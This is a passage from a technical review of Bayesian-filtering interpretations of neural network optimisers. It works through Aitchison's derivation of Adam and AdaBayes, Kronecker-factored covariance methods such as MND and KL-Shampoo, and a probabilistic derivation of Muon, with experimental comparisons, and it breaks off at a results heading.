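Abdi and colleagues use a Kalman filter to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from a handful of labelled examples. They freeze the original network and train only a small added part, which keeps the filter's computation manageable. They also change the filter so that observations far from the prediction cause smaller updates, which a standard Kalman filter doesn't do. Across six image datasets, their method was at least as accurate as other ways of adapting CLIP, such as learned text prompts. Because this compares whole adaptation methods, it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

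The same group's *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on the size of the gradient to three second-order optimisers, one of them a Kalman filter over the weights. The penalty favours flatter regions of the loss. The group reports faster training and better generalisation than AdamW on vision and language benchmarks. They also ran the Kalman filter without the penalty on a sentence-similarity task, where the penalised methods reduced the gradient faster than their unpenalised counterparts. At least some of the benefit on that task therefore came from the penalty, which is not part of the filtering equations.

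## Where the square root comes from in a filter over weights

Khan and colleagues had to add the square root to their weight model by hand, and the filter in Ollivier's equivalence doesn't produce one either. Aitchison (2020), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, derives the root by changing what the filter estimates to the best value of one weight given the current values of all the others. This value moves during training because the optimiser changes the other weights.

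### A target that moves

For the loss $w_1^2 + w_1w_2 + w_2^2$, the best value of $w_1$ at a fixed $w_2$ is $-w_2/2$. If training moves $w_2$ from 1 to 0.8, the best $w_1$ moves from −0.5 to −0.4, although the joint minimum stays at (0, 0). A filter that tracked the correlation between the two weights could calculate this shift, but one that treats each weight separately can only allow for some movement in the best value.

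For a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$ and its minimum at zero, the best value of weight $i$ is

$$w_i^* = -\frac{1}{H_{ii}}\sum_{j\ne i} H_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the current estimate of weight $j$. In principle we could find $w_i^*$ without any statistics, by holding the other weights still and trying every value of this one. Aitchison's answer is that doing so for every weight would cost far too much, so a probability distribution summarises what the optimiser can afford to know.

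To build a filter, he needs a model of the observations and a model of the movement. Dropping the index and writing $h$ for the weight's own curvature $H_{ii}$, they are

$$g_t \sim \mathcal N\big(h(\mu_t - w_t^*),\; h\big), \qquad w_{t+1}^* \sim \mathcal N\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\big)w_t^*,\; \eta^2\Big)$$

The loss is quadratic, so the mean gradient is proportional to the distance from the minimum. The noise is Gaussian because a batch gradient sums the gradients of many separate examples. Its variance equals the curvature, which holds for a log-likelihood when the model's predictions match the distribution of the data. Aitchison sums the loss over the batch instead of averaging it, so the curvature and the noise variance are both proportional to the batch size.

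The filter models each weight's movement as a discrete Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk with a pull towards zero. Each step shrinks the weight slightly and then adds noise with variance $\eta^2$. Without data, the pull and the noise balance when the weight's variance equals its prior variance $\sigma^2$ (not the variance of the gradient). Without the pull, the variance would keep growing forever.

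### The Kalman updates

Let $s$ be the posterior variance after the last batch and $P$ the predicted variance before the next one. The prediction step is

$$\mu \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\mu, \qquad P = \Big(1-\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)^2 s + \eta^2$$

The optimiser then computes the gradient at the predicted weight and applies Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{new}}} = \frac1P + h, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu - s_{\text{new}}\,g$$

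An observation with slope $h$ and noise variance $r$ adds $h^2/r$ to the precision. Setting $r = h$ reduces this to $h$, and the update then multiplies the gradient only by the posterior variance. The posterior variance is therefore the weight's learning rate, so weights with more uncertain targets take larger steps. Since $h$ isn't available to the optimiser, Aitchison replaces it with the squared gradient $g^2$.

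### Why constant drift gives a root

Ignore the pull towards zero for now. An observation reduces the variance from $P$ to $P/(1+hP)$, which is a reduction of about $hP^2$ when $hP$ is small. The movement of the target then adds process noise $q$. In a steady state the two cancel, so

$$h\,s^2 \approx q$$

If the process noise is a constant $\eta^2$, the solution is $s \approx \eta/\sqrt h$. With the average squared gradient in place of $h$, this becomes

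$$s \approx \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\langle g^2\rangle}}$$

which is Adam's normaliser, with $\eta$ as the learning rate.

Forgetting, which Ollivier equates with process noise proportional to the current covariance, gives a different result. For one weight, dividing the variance by $\beta$ before each batch gives, in a steady state,

$$\frac1s = \frac{\beta}{s} + h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{1-\beta}{h} \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\langle g^2\rangle}$$

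This is the mean-square normaliser of the earlier weight models. Forgetting adds little uncertainty to a weight whose estimate is already precise, whereas constant drift adds the same amount to every weight. The variance of a precisely estimated weight can therefore fall much further under forgetting. If typical gradients are ten times as large, the step scale falls by a factor of ten under constant drift and a hundred under forgetting.

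The exponent thus depends only on how the assumed drift varies with the current uncertainty. For example, if the drift variance were proportional to $\sqrt s$, the optimiser would divide by the mean square raised to the power 2/3.

### From Adam to SGD

The pull towards zero keeps the variance from growing when the gradients carry little information. To first order, it removes $\eta^2 s/\sigma^2$ of variance per step, and the balance becomes

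$$\langle g^2\rangle\, s^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{\sigma^2}\,s = \eta^2$$

Dividing by $\eta^2 s^2$ gives a quadratic equation in $1/s$, with the positive solution

$$\frac1s = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4\sigma^4\langle g^2\rangle}{\eta^2}}\,\right]$$

The table shows the resulting step scales for $\eta = 0.001$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, with the two simpler rules for comparison.

| Root-mean-square gradient | Forgetting, $\beta = 0.999$ | Constant drift, no pull (Adam) | Constant drift with pull |
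|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00062 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |

The full formula is close to Adam when gradients are large. When they are small, the step scale levels off at $\sigma^2$, so the update approaches SGD. The formula is in effect a smoothed minimum of the two learning rates.

Aitchison uses this limit to set $\sigma^2$. The usual SGD learning rate of about 0.1 applies to averaged gradients, so the equivalent rate for summed gradients, with about 100 examples per batch, is about 0.001. He then checks this value against common initialisation schemes, which give each weight a variance of about one over its number of inputs. A typical convolution with 100 input channels and a 3×3 window has 900 inputs, which gives a variance of about 0.0011, so the two values roughly agree.

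The limit also has a similar effect to a large $\varepsilon$ in Adam. The rule $\eta/(\sqrt{\langle g^2\rangle}+\varepsilon)$ levels off at $\eta/\varepsilon$ for small gradients, so setting $\varepsilon = \eta/\sigma^2$ gives the same limits for very small and very large gradients. The difference is largest at the crossover, where this rule gives 0.0005 instead of 0.00062. For averaged gradients, this $\varepsilon$ equals Adam's learning rate divided by SGD's. With the usual learning rates it is 0.01, a million times Adam's default.

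The filter also determines how long past squared gradients affect $s$. Near the steady state, their effect fades over roughly 50 steps when the root-mean-square gradient is 10, and over roughly 1,000 steps when it is 0.1. Adam's $\beta_2$ sets the same period for every weight. *A Unified Theory of Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent as Bayesian Filtering* (Aitchison, 2018), which presents an earlier version of the theory, argues that the filter's varying period should help convergence. Adam can fail to converge if it averages squared gradients over too short a period, but the filter's period lengthens as $\eta$ falls. The paper leaves the proof to future work.

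All of this describes the steady state, and the square root emerges only over many steps. When the gradient changes suddenly, a single gradient $g$ changes the weight by $g/(1/P+g^2)$, so an outlier is divided by a mean-square normaliser, without the root. With $P = 0.001$, a gradient of 100 moves the weight by 0.0091, but a gradient of 1,000 moves it by only 0.001.

### How decoupled weight decay appears

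The pull towards zero shrinks the mean in the prediction step, before the gradient arrives. Only the loss gradient is multiplied by the posterior variance. The combined update for large gradients is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} \approx \Big(1-\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\mu - \eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{\langle g^2\rangle}}$$

This is AdamW's decoupled weight decay. In the filter, the decay comes from the target's assumed movement, not from a term in the loss, so the normaliser doesn't affect it.

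The 2018 version also concludes that the optimiser should compute the gradient after shrinking the weights, which standard AdamW doesn't do, and that it might need no separate weight-decay setting, because $\eta$ and $\sigma^2$ already determine the decay.

The 2020 paper gives up the second of these advantages by replacing $\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ in the mean update with a free parameter. In the paper's image experiments, Aitchison used a decay of 0.00005 per step, about thirteen times less than the derived value, which would have been about 0.00064. He kept the derived value in the variance update, so the two updates rest on different assumptions about how the same target moves. The derivation therefore explains the form of AdamW's decay but not its strength.

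### AdaBayes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Aitchison derives two optimisers from the theory. AdaBayes applies the variance updates at every step, while AdaBayes-FP uses the steady-state formula with Adam's running average of squared gradients. The published pseudocode for AdaBayes-FP also contains a line that shrinks $\sigma^2$ at every step, but the derivation treats $\sigma^2$ as a constant, so the formula is safer to follow. On a 34-layer ResNet, the learning rates that AdaBayes reached for individual weights closely followed the steady-state formula. This confirms the steady-state algebra on real gradients, but not the assumptions behind it.

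For the main comparison, he trained that ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with batches of 128. He took the code, the baselines' tuned settings and the learning-rate cut at epoch 150 from earlier work on AdaBound and AMSBound, but trained for longer than the original 200 epochs. Those two methods also combine adaptive and non-adaptive behaviour. The new optimisers used $\eta = 0.001$ and an SGD learning rate of 0.1. Each cell gives the lowest test error in per cent, then the lowest test loss.

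| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.17 / 0.174 | 5.58 / 0.177 | 22.71 / 0.833 | 21.29 / 0.774 |
| Adam | 7.11 / 0.239 | 6.69 / 0.230 | 27.59 / 1.049 | 26.64 / 1.074 |
| AdamW | 5.08 / 0.239 | 5.19 / 0.214 | 24.85 / 1.142 | 23.48 / 1.043 |
| AdaBound | 5.14 / 0.220 | 4.85 / 0.210 | 23.06 / 1.004 | 22.21 / 1.050 |
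| AMSBound | 4.94 / 0.210 | 4.96 / 0.219 | 23.00 / 1.003 | 22.36 / 1.017 |
| AdaBayes | 4.84 / 0.229 | 4.56 / 0.222 | 22.92 / 0.969 | 22.09 / 1.079 |
| AdaBayes-FP | 5.23 / 0.187 | 4.91 / 0.176 | 23.12 / 0.935 | 22.60 / 0.934 |

In every column, the best adaptive optimiser is one of the two new methods, but sometimes only narrowly. AdaBayes leads AMSBound by 0.08 points on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, and the results have no error bars. SGD has the best result on five of the eight measures: both error and loss on CIFAR-100 with either network, and loss on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet. Aitchison concludes only that his methods are comparable to other leading adaptive methods and that SGD often beats all of them.

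The most informative comparison is between AdaBayes-FP and AdamW, because AdaBayes-FP becomes AdamW when $\sigma^2$ is infinite. A finite $\sigma^2$ lowered the test loss in all four cases and the error in three. But both methods have the square root, so the benefit comes from limiting the learning rate of weights with small gradients. AdamW with a large $\varepsilon$ might have improved as much. Testing the explanation of the root itself would have required a version with proportional process noise, which the comparison did not include.

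The 2018 paper tested earlier versions of the filter on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network and 30 runs per method. The Bayesian versions of RMSprop and Adam had considerably lower test loss than the originals and somewhat lower classification error.

NeurIPS (2020) reviewers praised the later paper's perspective but found its approximations strong and its experiments inconclusive. One proposed a more revealing test on a network with six to eight sigmoid layers, which in the reviewer's experience Adam can train and SGD can't. If AdaBayes could train such a network, its switch to Adam-like behaviour would have a practical benefit. The meta-review recommended acceptance, although there was no consensus on whether the idea was interesting enough to outweigh the weak experiments. Independent tests of AdaBayes seem to be scarce. *Descending through a Crowded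 Valley* (2020), a benchmark of deep-learning optimisers, lists AdaBayes among the methods considered, but the listing doesn't report a test result.

### How much depends on each premise

#### Quadratic loss

Aitchison justifies the quadratic approximation to the loss with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which a posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulates. The theorem describes a well-identified model near its best parameters. A network starts far from any minimum and can have more weights than training examples, so the theorem gives little support for the approximation during most of training. His empirical check of the approximation on batches is more relevant evidence.

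The filter also treats every batch as new information. The 2018 paper states that this is valid only for the first pass through the data. At a batch size of 128, one pass through CIFAR's 50,000 training images takes 391 steps. If the filter's estimate of a weight uses the last 1,000 steps, each image is therefore counted two or three times, and the estimated variance is too small.

#### Curvature from squared gradients

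This substitution looks like the weakest premise, since Kunstner and colleagues had shown how badly squared gradients can misrepresent curvature. One reviewer cited their paper, and another suspected that the substitution was what produced the root. However, the steady-state root doesn't need it. Suppose that the gradient noise has some variance $r$ unrelated to the curvature $h$. Each observation then adds $h^2/r$ to the precision, and the update multiplies the gradient by $sh/r$. With constant drift and no pull,

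$$\frac{h^2}{r}\,s^2 \approx \eta^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \approx \frac{\eta\sqrt r}{h}, \qquad \frac{s\,h}{r} \approx \frac{\eta}{\sqrt r}$$

High curvature makes each gradient more informative about the target, which lowers the variance, but it also makes a given gradient correspond to a smaller distance from the target. These effects cancel, so the right divisor is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Adam's $\sqrt v$ is close to this whenever noise dominates the mean gradient.

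Under forgetting, the same calculation gives a multiplier of $(1-\beta)/h$, which depends on the true curvature, not the noise. The objection to the empirical Fisher therefore matters much less for this filter than for filters with a mean-square normaliser. The objection still applies to the SGD limit, where the multiplier is $\sigma^2h/r$ and equals $\sigma^2$ only if noise and curvature match.

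The 2018 version comes closer to this divisor than the published one. It recommends either computing gradients with labels drawn from the model or subtracting the average gradient before squaring. The second option divides by a standard deviation, as Centered Adam does.

#### Momentum

The filter's update uses only the current gradient, but AdaBayes replaces it with the running average to match common practice. Each gradient still has a total weight of about one, but its effect is spread over roughly ten steps, whereas the variance update counts it in full immediately. One reviewer asked for a justification, but the published paper presents the replacement simply as a modification.

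In 2018, Aitchison tried to derive momentum by treating it as a second unknown alongside the weight. The resulting filter updates the weight both through the momentum and directly from the current gradient. To get Adam, he had to delete the direct term, and he wrote that he couldn't justify this analytically.

Other filters produce momentum more naturally, but they estimate the gradient rather than the weights. *FIBER* (2026), a method for training with deliberately noisy gradients to protect private data, contrasts two models of a moving gradient. Modelling the gradient as a random walk gives the ordinary running average, while assuming that it tends to keep changing in the same direction gives a filter that smooths the prediction errors instead. Combining a gradient filter with Aitchison's weight filter would supply both halves of Adam's update, but it would process the same observations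 twice, under two unconnected models.

#### The assumed drift

The square root depends on the assumption that process noise is constant, so this assumption matters most. Aitchison argues that because the other weights follow gradients, and gradients are roughly Gaussian, the target's movement should also be roughly Gaussian. This supports the assumed shape of the noise, but not the assumption that the noise is the same for every weight.

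His own formula for the target suggests that the drift should vary. When the other weights move, $w_i^*$ shifts by an amount divided by $H_{ii}$, so the variance of the drift contains a factor of $1/H_{ii}^2$, which the published expression for $\eta^2$ omits. A constant $\eta$ is reasonable if weights with high curvature are also more strongly coupled to the others. If the coupling were the same for every weight, $\eta$ would be proportional to $1/h$. The multiplier $\eta/\sqrt r$ would then depend on the curvature again, and would be proportional to $h^{-3/2}$ when $r = h$.

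The optimiser's steps can't show whether the model of the process noise is right, because any filter in balance moves its estimate about as much as the target moves under its model. In a steady state, the mean square of the filter's steps is $s^2\langle g^2\rangle$, which equals $\eta^2$ by the balance condition, so the steps have the constant typical size that the model assumes. Under forgetting, the steps match the process noise too. Measuring $w_i^*$ directly for a sample of weights, by holding the others still at successive steps, would test the assumption. It would also show whether the target moves randomly or in a steady direction, as it might when the rest of the network is learning.

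The size of the drift is also chosen empirically. Aitchison sets $\eta$ to the learning rate that works best for Adam, so the theory doesn't predict its value. Bencomo and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to estimate process noise accurately for most time-varying systems, because the true state is rarely available for comparison. They also note that existing filters are sensitive to errors in this estimate.

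#### Independent weights

The target moves because the filter estimates each weight separately. With a quadratic loss and the full covariance, the unknown would be the joint minimum, which is fixed, so the filter would need no process noise.

Engineers still add process noise in practice. *RuNNer 2.0* (2026), software for training networks that predict the energies of atomic structures, includes a Kalman filter with a full covariance matrix over all the weights. Its optional process noise starts large and decays exponentially. Together with a schedule for the measurement noise, it keeps the covariance from collapsing too early and keeps the filter responsive to new data. The full covariance matrix already includes the correlations between weights, so the process noise compensates for other imperfections in the filter.

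The root doesn't require independence either. If every direction in weight space has the same constant process noise $\eta^2$, the steady-state balance for a full covariance matrix $S$ is

$$S H S \approx \eta^2 I \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S \approx \eta\, H^{-1/2}$$

The scalar square root becomes the inverse square root of a matrix, which also rescales combinations of weights. A large network would need a more efficient structure, and Aitchison suggests Kronecker factorisation, which builds the large matrix from two much smaller ones.

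## Matrix-shaped gradients: Shampoo and Muon

Adam tracks a separate variance for each weight but no correlations between weights. Suppose the gradients of two weights each have noise variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The noise then has variance 1.9 along the direction where both weights move together and 0.1 along the direction where they move apart. Adam scales both directions equally because the two weights have the same variance. Whitening with the full covariance matrix would scale steps in the low-variance direction 4.4 times as much as steps in the high-variance one.

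The Gaussian objective handles correlated coordinates without modification. For a gradient vector $g$ with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the mean update is still momentum, and the covariance update is

$$\Sigma' = \beta\,\Sigma_{\text{old}} + \beta(1-\beta)(g-m_{\text{old}})(g-m_{\text{old}})^\top$$

The full matrix is too large to store. For a model with 124 million parameters, it has about 15 quadrillion entries, which would take about 31,000 terabytes at two bytes each. Parshakova and colleagues put it at over 300 terabytes, which is far too low. A usable method needs a covariance described by far fewer numbers.

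### One covariance for rows, one for columns

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, so their gradients are matrices too. Take a gradient $G$ with $a$ rows and $b$ columns. The matrix normal distribution describes it with a mean matrix $M$, an $a\times a$ row covariance $R$ and a $b\times b$ column covariance $C$:

$$G = M + R^{1/2} Z\, C^{1/2}$$

where the entries of $Z$ are independent standard Gaussians. The covariance between entries $(i,j)$ and $(k,l)$ is then $R_{ik}C_{jl}$. If we stack the columns of $G$ into one long vector, its covariance is the Kronecker product $C\otimes R$, a large matrix built by replacing each entry of $C$ with that entry times a full copy of $R$.

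For a layer of 2,048 by 768 weights, the full covariance has about 2.5 trillion entries, while $R$ and $C$ together have 4.8 million. The whitened step also becomes affordable, because it needs only the inverse square roots of the two small matrices:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \alpha\, R^{-1/2} M\, C^{-1/2}$$

This structure strongly restricts the noise, because each entry's variance must be the product of its row and column variances. If the row variances are 1 and 4 and the column variances are 1 and 9, the four entries must have variances 1, 9, 4 and 36. The structure cannot exactly represent a single noisy entry in a matrix with little noise elsewhere.

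### Update, then project

Even if the old covariance is a Kronecker product, the updated $\Sigma'$ generally isn't, because the new gradient adds a term of a different shape. Parshakova and colleagues therefore replace $\Sigma'$ with the Kronecker product closest to it in KL divergence, with $\Sigma'$ as the first argument. The mean update stays the same, and the remaining problem is to minimise

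$$\log|C\otimes R| + \mathrm{tr}\big((C\otimes R)^{-1}\Sigma'\big)$$

With $C$ fixed, this is an ordinary Gaussian covariance fit for $R$, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Writing $X = G - M_{\text{old}}$ for the deviation from the old mean, the two solutions are

$$\begin{aligned}
R &= \frac{\beta}{b}\,\mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}C_{\text{old}})\,R_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{b}\,X C^{-1}X^\top\\
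C &= \frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{tr}(R^{-1}R_{\text{old}})\,C_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{a}\,X^\top R^{-1}X
\end{aligned}$$

The factor $C^{-1}$ in the first line whitens the columns, so each of the $b$ columns counts as one observation of the row covariance. Alternating between the two lines converges to the unique best product. Doubling $C$ and halving $R$ leaves this product unchanged, so the method fixes their relative scale by giving them equal traces. One pass per gradient was enough in practice.

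This is the MN method, for matrix normal. Its cheaper version, MND, restricts $R$ and $C$ to diagonal matrices, which leaves one number per row and one per column. A small example shows how the restriction spreads information. Suppose a 2×2 gradient has variance 1 everywhere, $\beta = 0.9$, and the deviations from the old mean are 3 in the top-left entry and 1 elsewhere. Separate variances would become 1.71 for the top-left entry and 0.99 for the others. One pass of MND gives

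$$\begin{pmatrix}1.53 & 1.17\\ 1.12 & 0.86\end{pmatrix}$$

so part of the surprise raises the variances of the other entries in the same row and column.

### Shampoo and KL-Shampoo

Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018, predates this derivation. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) recalls that its original purpose was to bound the matrix used by full-matrix Adagrad, an older method that accumulates products of all pairs of gradient coordinates. Shampoo accumulates one matrix, $GG^\top$, for the rows and another, $G^\top G$, for the columns. The original step multiplies the gradient by the inverse fourth root of each matrix, but later versions often use inverse square roots, which fit the whitening formula.

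Lin, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Shampoo and SOAP via Kullback–Leibler Minimization*, reinterpreted these matrices as covariance estimates. They show that Shampoo's row matrix is the best fit in KL divergence, up to a constant, if the column covariance is the identity, and vice versa. But Shampoo uses both matrices at once, and together they don't solve the joint problem. Their alternative, KL-Shampoo, fits a matrix normal distribution with mean zero:

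$$R = \beta_2 R_{\text{old}} + \frac{1-\beta_2}{b}\,G\,C_{\text{old}}^{-1}G^\top, \qquad C = \beta_2 C_{\text{old}} + \frac{1-\beta_2}{a}\,G^\top R_{\text{old}}^{-1}G$$

(In the original notation, $\beta_2$ is the weight on the new gradient, so it equals one minus the $\beta_2$ here.) Each update is a small step towards the KL solution, whereas MN solves for each factor exactly, given the other.

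The choice of KL divergence matters for the result. *How Bregman Divergences Shape Shampoo* (2026) lists the row statistic that each of several divergences produces:

| Divergence | Row statistic | Effect of a noisy column |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius (squared difference) | $GCG^\top/\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$ | Counts for more |
| Von Neumann | $GG^\top/\mathrm{tr}(C)$ | No reweighting |
| KL | $GC^{-1}G^\top/b$ | Counts for less |

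Reducing the influence of noisy columns is statistically desirable in a covariance estimate, and there is also a numerical benefit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) finds that KL-Shampoo's factors scale with the singular values of the gradient, which measure its strength along different directions, while Shampoo's scale with their squares. If the largest singular value is 1,000 times the smallest, KL-Shampoo inverts matrices whose eigenvalues span a factor of 1,000, rather than a million as in Shampoo.

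KL-Shampoo differs from MN in four main ways. It uses the gradient itself instead of its deviation from the mean, it can use a separate decay rate for the factors, it omits the extra $\beta$ on new observations, and it updates both factors from the old values instead of using the new $R$ to compute $C$. The extra $\beta$ is the least important difference because, with uncentred gradients, it shrinks the long-run covariance by a constant factor of $\beta$, which a slightly smaller learning rate offsets.

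### Which differences mattered

Parshakova and colleagues again trained GPT-small on 2.5 billion tokens of FineWeb, with three seeds per setting and a range of learning rates for each method. The table gives each method's mean validation loss at its best learning rate. The AdamW result comes from a companion comparison on the same model and data, where they chose learning rates using shorter runs.

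| Method | Row and column factors | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| MND | Diagonal | 3.373 |
| MND, uncentred | Diagonal | 3.376 |
| AdamW | None | 3.381 |
| MND, uncentred, separate decay rate | Diagonal | 3.409 |
| KL-Shampoo | Full | 3.444 |
| MN | Full | 3.453 |
| MN, uncentred, separate decay rate | Full | 3.455 |
| MN, uncentred | Full | 3.458 |
| Distributed Shampoo | Full | 3.494 |

Subtracting the mean lowers the loss by only 0.003 with diagonal factors and 0.005 with full ones, which is consistent with the tie between Adam and Centered Adam. Using a separate decay rate of 0.99 for the factors raises the loss by 0.033 in MND, where the shared rate is 0.925, but makes no real difference in MN. The experiment tests only one alternative rate, with a memory of 100 steps instead of about 13, so the MND result may mean that 100 steps is too long, not that the two rates have to be equal.

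The largest difference is between diagonal and full factors, and it is the opposite of what the theory suggests. Full factors can represent correlations within the rows and columns, which was the reason for leaving Adam's diagonal model, yet MN is 0.08 worse than MND. MND represents no correlations. Each of its variances is the product of a row number and a column number, so its covariance is a special case of the one in Centered Adam. Whatever MND gains over AdamW comes from pooling information across rows and columns. The gain is only 0.008 and could largely reflect the different protocol, since KL-Shampoo and Distributed Shampoo each scored 0.005 to 0.007 worse in the companion comparison than in the main one.

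Parshakova and colleagues attribute MN's poor results to numerical problems. The method has to invert $R$ and $C$, and the fast way to do this on a GPU is the Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplications. When they tried it on a 768×768 matrix of accumulated gradients from GPT-small, the iteration broke down after 37 steps in 16-bit arithmetic, although it reached an accurate inverse in 64-bit arithmetic. They also simplified MN's updates and mixed a multiple of the identity into each factor to keep training stable. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether correlations help. However, KL-Shampoo avoids this iteration and also performed worse than AdamW.

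On GPT-medium, MND again had the lowest loss, closely followed by its uncentred version. All three MND variants beat both Shampoo implementations. KL-Shampoo and Distributed Shampoo reversed order, so the KL estimate did not consistently beat Shampoo's own across model sizes.

It was more consistent in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, who trained four language models with 123 to 227 million parameters, including a recurrent network and a mixture of experts. They gave every method 150 runs with randomly chosen settings. On all four models, KL-Shampoo beat Meta's implementation of Shampoo. It also beat SOAP, which runs Adam in the coordinate system defined by Shampoo's factors. Shampoo usually needs grafting, which rescales its step to the length of Adam's, but KL-Shampoo did not. Without grafting, all 150 runs of the square-root version of Shampoo failed to train the recurrent network.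 To separate the effect of the estimate from that of the software, Lin and colleagues wrote their own versions of Shampoo with the same numerical methods as KL-Shampoo. The KL estimate still did better than Shampoo's original estimate and those based on the Frobenius and von Neumann divergences.

These results are consistent with those of Parshakova and colleagues, where KL-Shampoo also beat Distributed Shampoo on GPT-small, but they suggest caution about the finding that KL-Shampoo did worse than MND. Parshakova and colleagues varied only the learning rate for KL-Shampoo, while Lin and colleagues searched over many settings at once. In both papers, the newly proposed method performed best.

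### Muon's step as the most probable direction

Muon discards more information than Shampoo. We can write a momentum matrix as $M = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values. Muon replaces every singular value with one and steps along the polar factor $UV^\top$:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{Polar}(M_t), \qquad \mathrm{Polar}(USV^\top) = UV^\top$$

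For a 1×1 matrix the polar factor is the sign of $M$, so Muon is a matrix version of Signum. Shampoo's original fourth-root step also gives the polar factor, $UV^\top$, when applied to a single square gradient with no history, because the two fourth roots together cancel the singular values.

To derive Muon, Parshakova and colleagues change the unknown. In place of the gradient's mean and covariance, they estimate a direction $D$, which must be a matrix whose singular values all equal one. The gradient is this direction plus independent noise of variance one in every entry. Because the sum of squared entries is the same for every allowed $D$, the Gaussian likelihood simplifies to

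$$p(G\mid D) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\lVert G-D\rVert^2\big) \propto \exp\langle G, D\rangle$$

where $\langle G,D\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The prior is a Matrix Langevin distribution, which favours directions aligned with the old momentum:

$$p(D) \propto \exp\big(\lambda\,\langle M_{\text{old}}, D\rangle\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the momentum average appears:

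$$p(D\mid G) \propto \exp\big\langle \lambda M_{\text{old}} + G,\; D\big\rangle = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{1-\beta}\langle M, D\rangle\Big), \qquad M = \beta M_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)G$$

The most probable direction maximises $\langle M, D\rangle$, which equals $\sum_i s_i\,u_i^\top D v_i$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of $M$ and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its singular vectors. Each $u_i^\top D v_i$ is at most one, and all of them reach one when $D = UV^\top$, so Muon's step is the posterior mode. Raising the posterior to the power $\beta$ gives the next prior, as in the gradient model. The same inner product appears in a non-statistical derivation. *Move on Muon* (2026) describes the polar factor $UV^\top$ as the steepest-descent direction under a limit on the largest singular value.

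Unlike the earlier model of the gradient, this one leads directly to a step, but it assumes much of the answer by supposing that the true gradient has equal singular values. An estimate restricted to such matrices will have equal singular values whatever the data. Real momentum matrices are very different. In *NorMuon*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined one during the training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model and found that a few directions dominated.

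The update also depends on using the posterior mode rather than the mean. With one weight, $D$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and its posterior mean is $\tanh\!\big(M/(1-\beta)\big)$, a damped sign much like the sign-confidence rules for Adam. At $\beta = 0.9$, a momentum of 0.65 gives a mean of almost exactly 1. A momentum of 0.00065 gives a mean of 0.0065, so the two signs are almost equally probable, but the mode is still $+1$ and the optimiser takes a full step. The same Bayesian model could therefore justify either Muon or a damped version of it. The amount of damping would also depend on the scale of the loss, because the model fixes the noise variance at one.

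### Unequal noise

A fixed noise variance is unrealistic, and removing it is how the theory arrives at a new optimiser. Parshakova and colleagues give the noise a row covariance $R$ and a column covariance $C$, and set the mean gradient to $R^{1/2}DC^{1/2}$. Whitening the gradient then recovers the previous model exactly, with mean $D$ and unit noise. The resulting method averages whitened gradients instead of raw ones before taking the polar factor:

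$$\widetilde M = \beta\,\widetilde M_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,R^{-1/2} G\, C^{-1/2}, \qquad D = \mathrm{Polar}(\widetilde M)$$

The practical version, MND-Muon, has diagonal factors with entries $r_i$ and $c_j$. For given $c_j$ and the previous direction, the best row variance has a closed form:

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\sqrt{y_i^2 + 4b\,x_i} - y_i}{2b}\right)^{\!2}, \qquad x_i = \sum_j \frac{\beta\, r_i^{\text{old}}c_j^{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)G_{ij}^2}{c_j}, \qquad y_i = (1-\beta)\sum_j \frac{G_{ij}D_{ij}^{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{c_j}}$$

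If $y_i$ is zero, this is an average of squared gradients, $x_i/b$. $y_i$ measures how well the new gradient agrees with the old direction, and agreement lowers the estimated noise. In the one-weight case with an old variance of 1 and $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient of 2 raises the variance to 1.09 if the old direction was positive and to 1.55 if it was negative. Subtracting the mean serves the same purpose in MN.

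The Bayesian interpretation is weaker here than for Muon. When the factors $R$ and $C$ are fixed, the posterior over $D$ is still a proper Matrix Langevin distribution. But the joint posterior over $D$, $R$ and $C$ can't be normalised, because rescaling one factor against the other leaves the density unchanged and makes its integral infinite. The joint problem is therefore only penalised likelihood estimation. Updating the blocks in turn never increases its objective, but may stop at a point that isn't the global minimum.

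The assumed mean is also odd, because for a single weight with noise standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean gradient must be $\pm\sigma$. Every weight therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio of magnitude one. MN and Adam's gradient model both leave the mean free.

### Results against Muon and NorMuon

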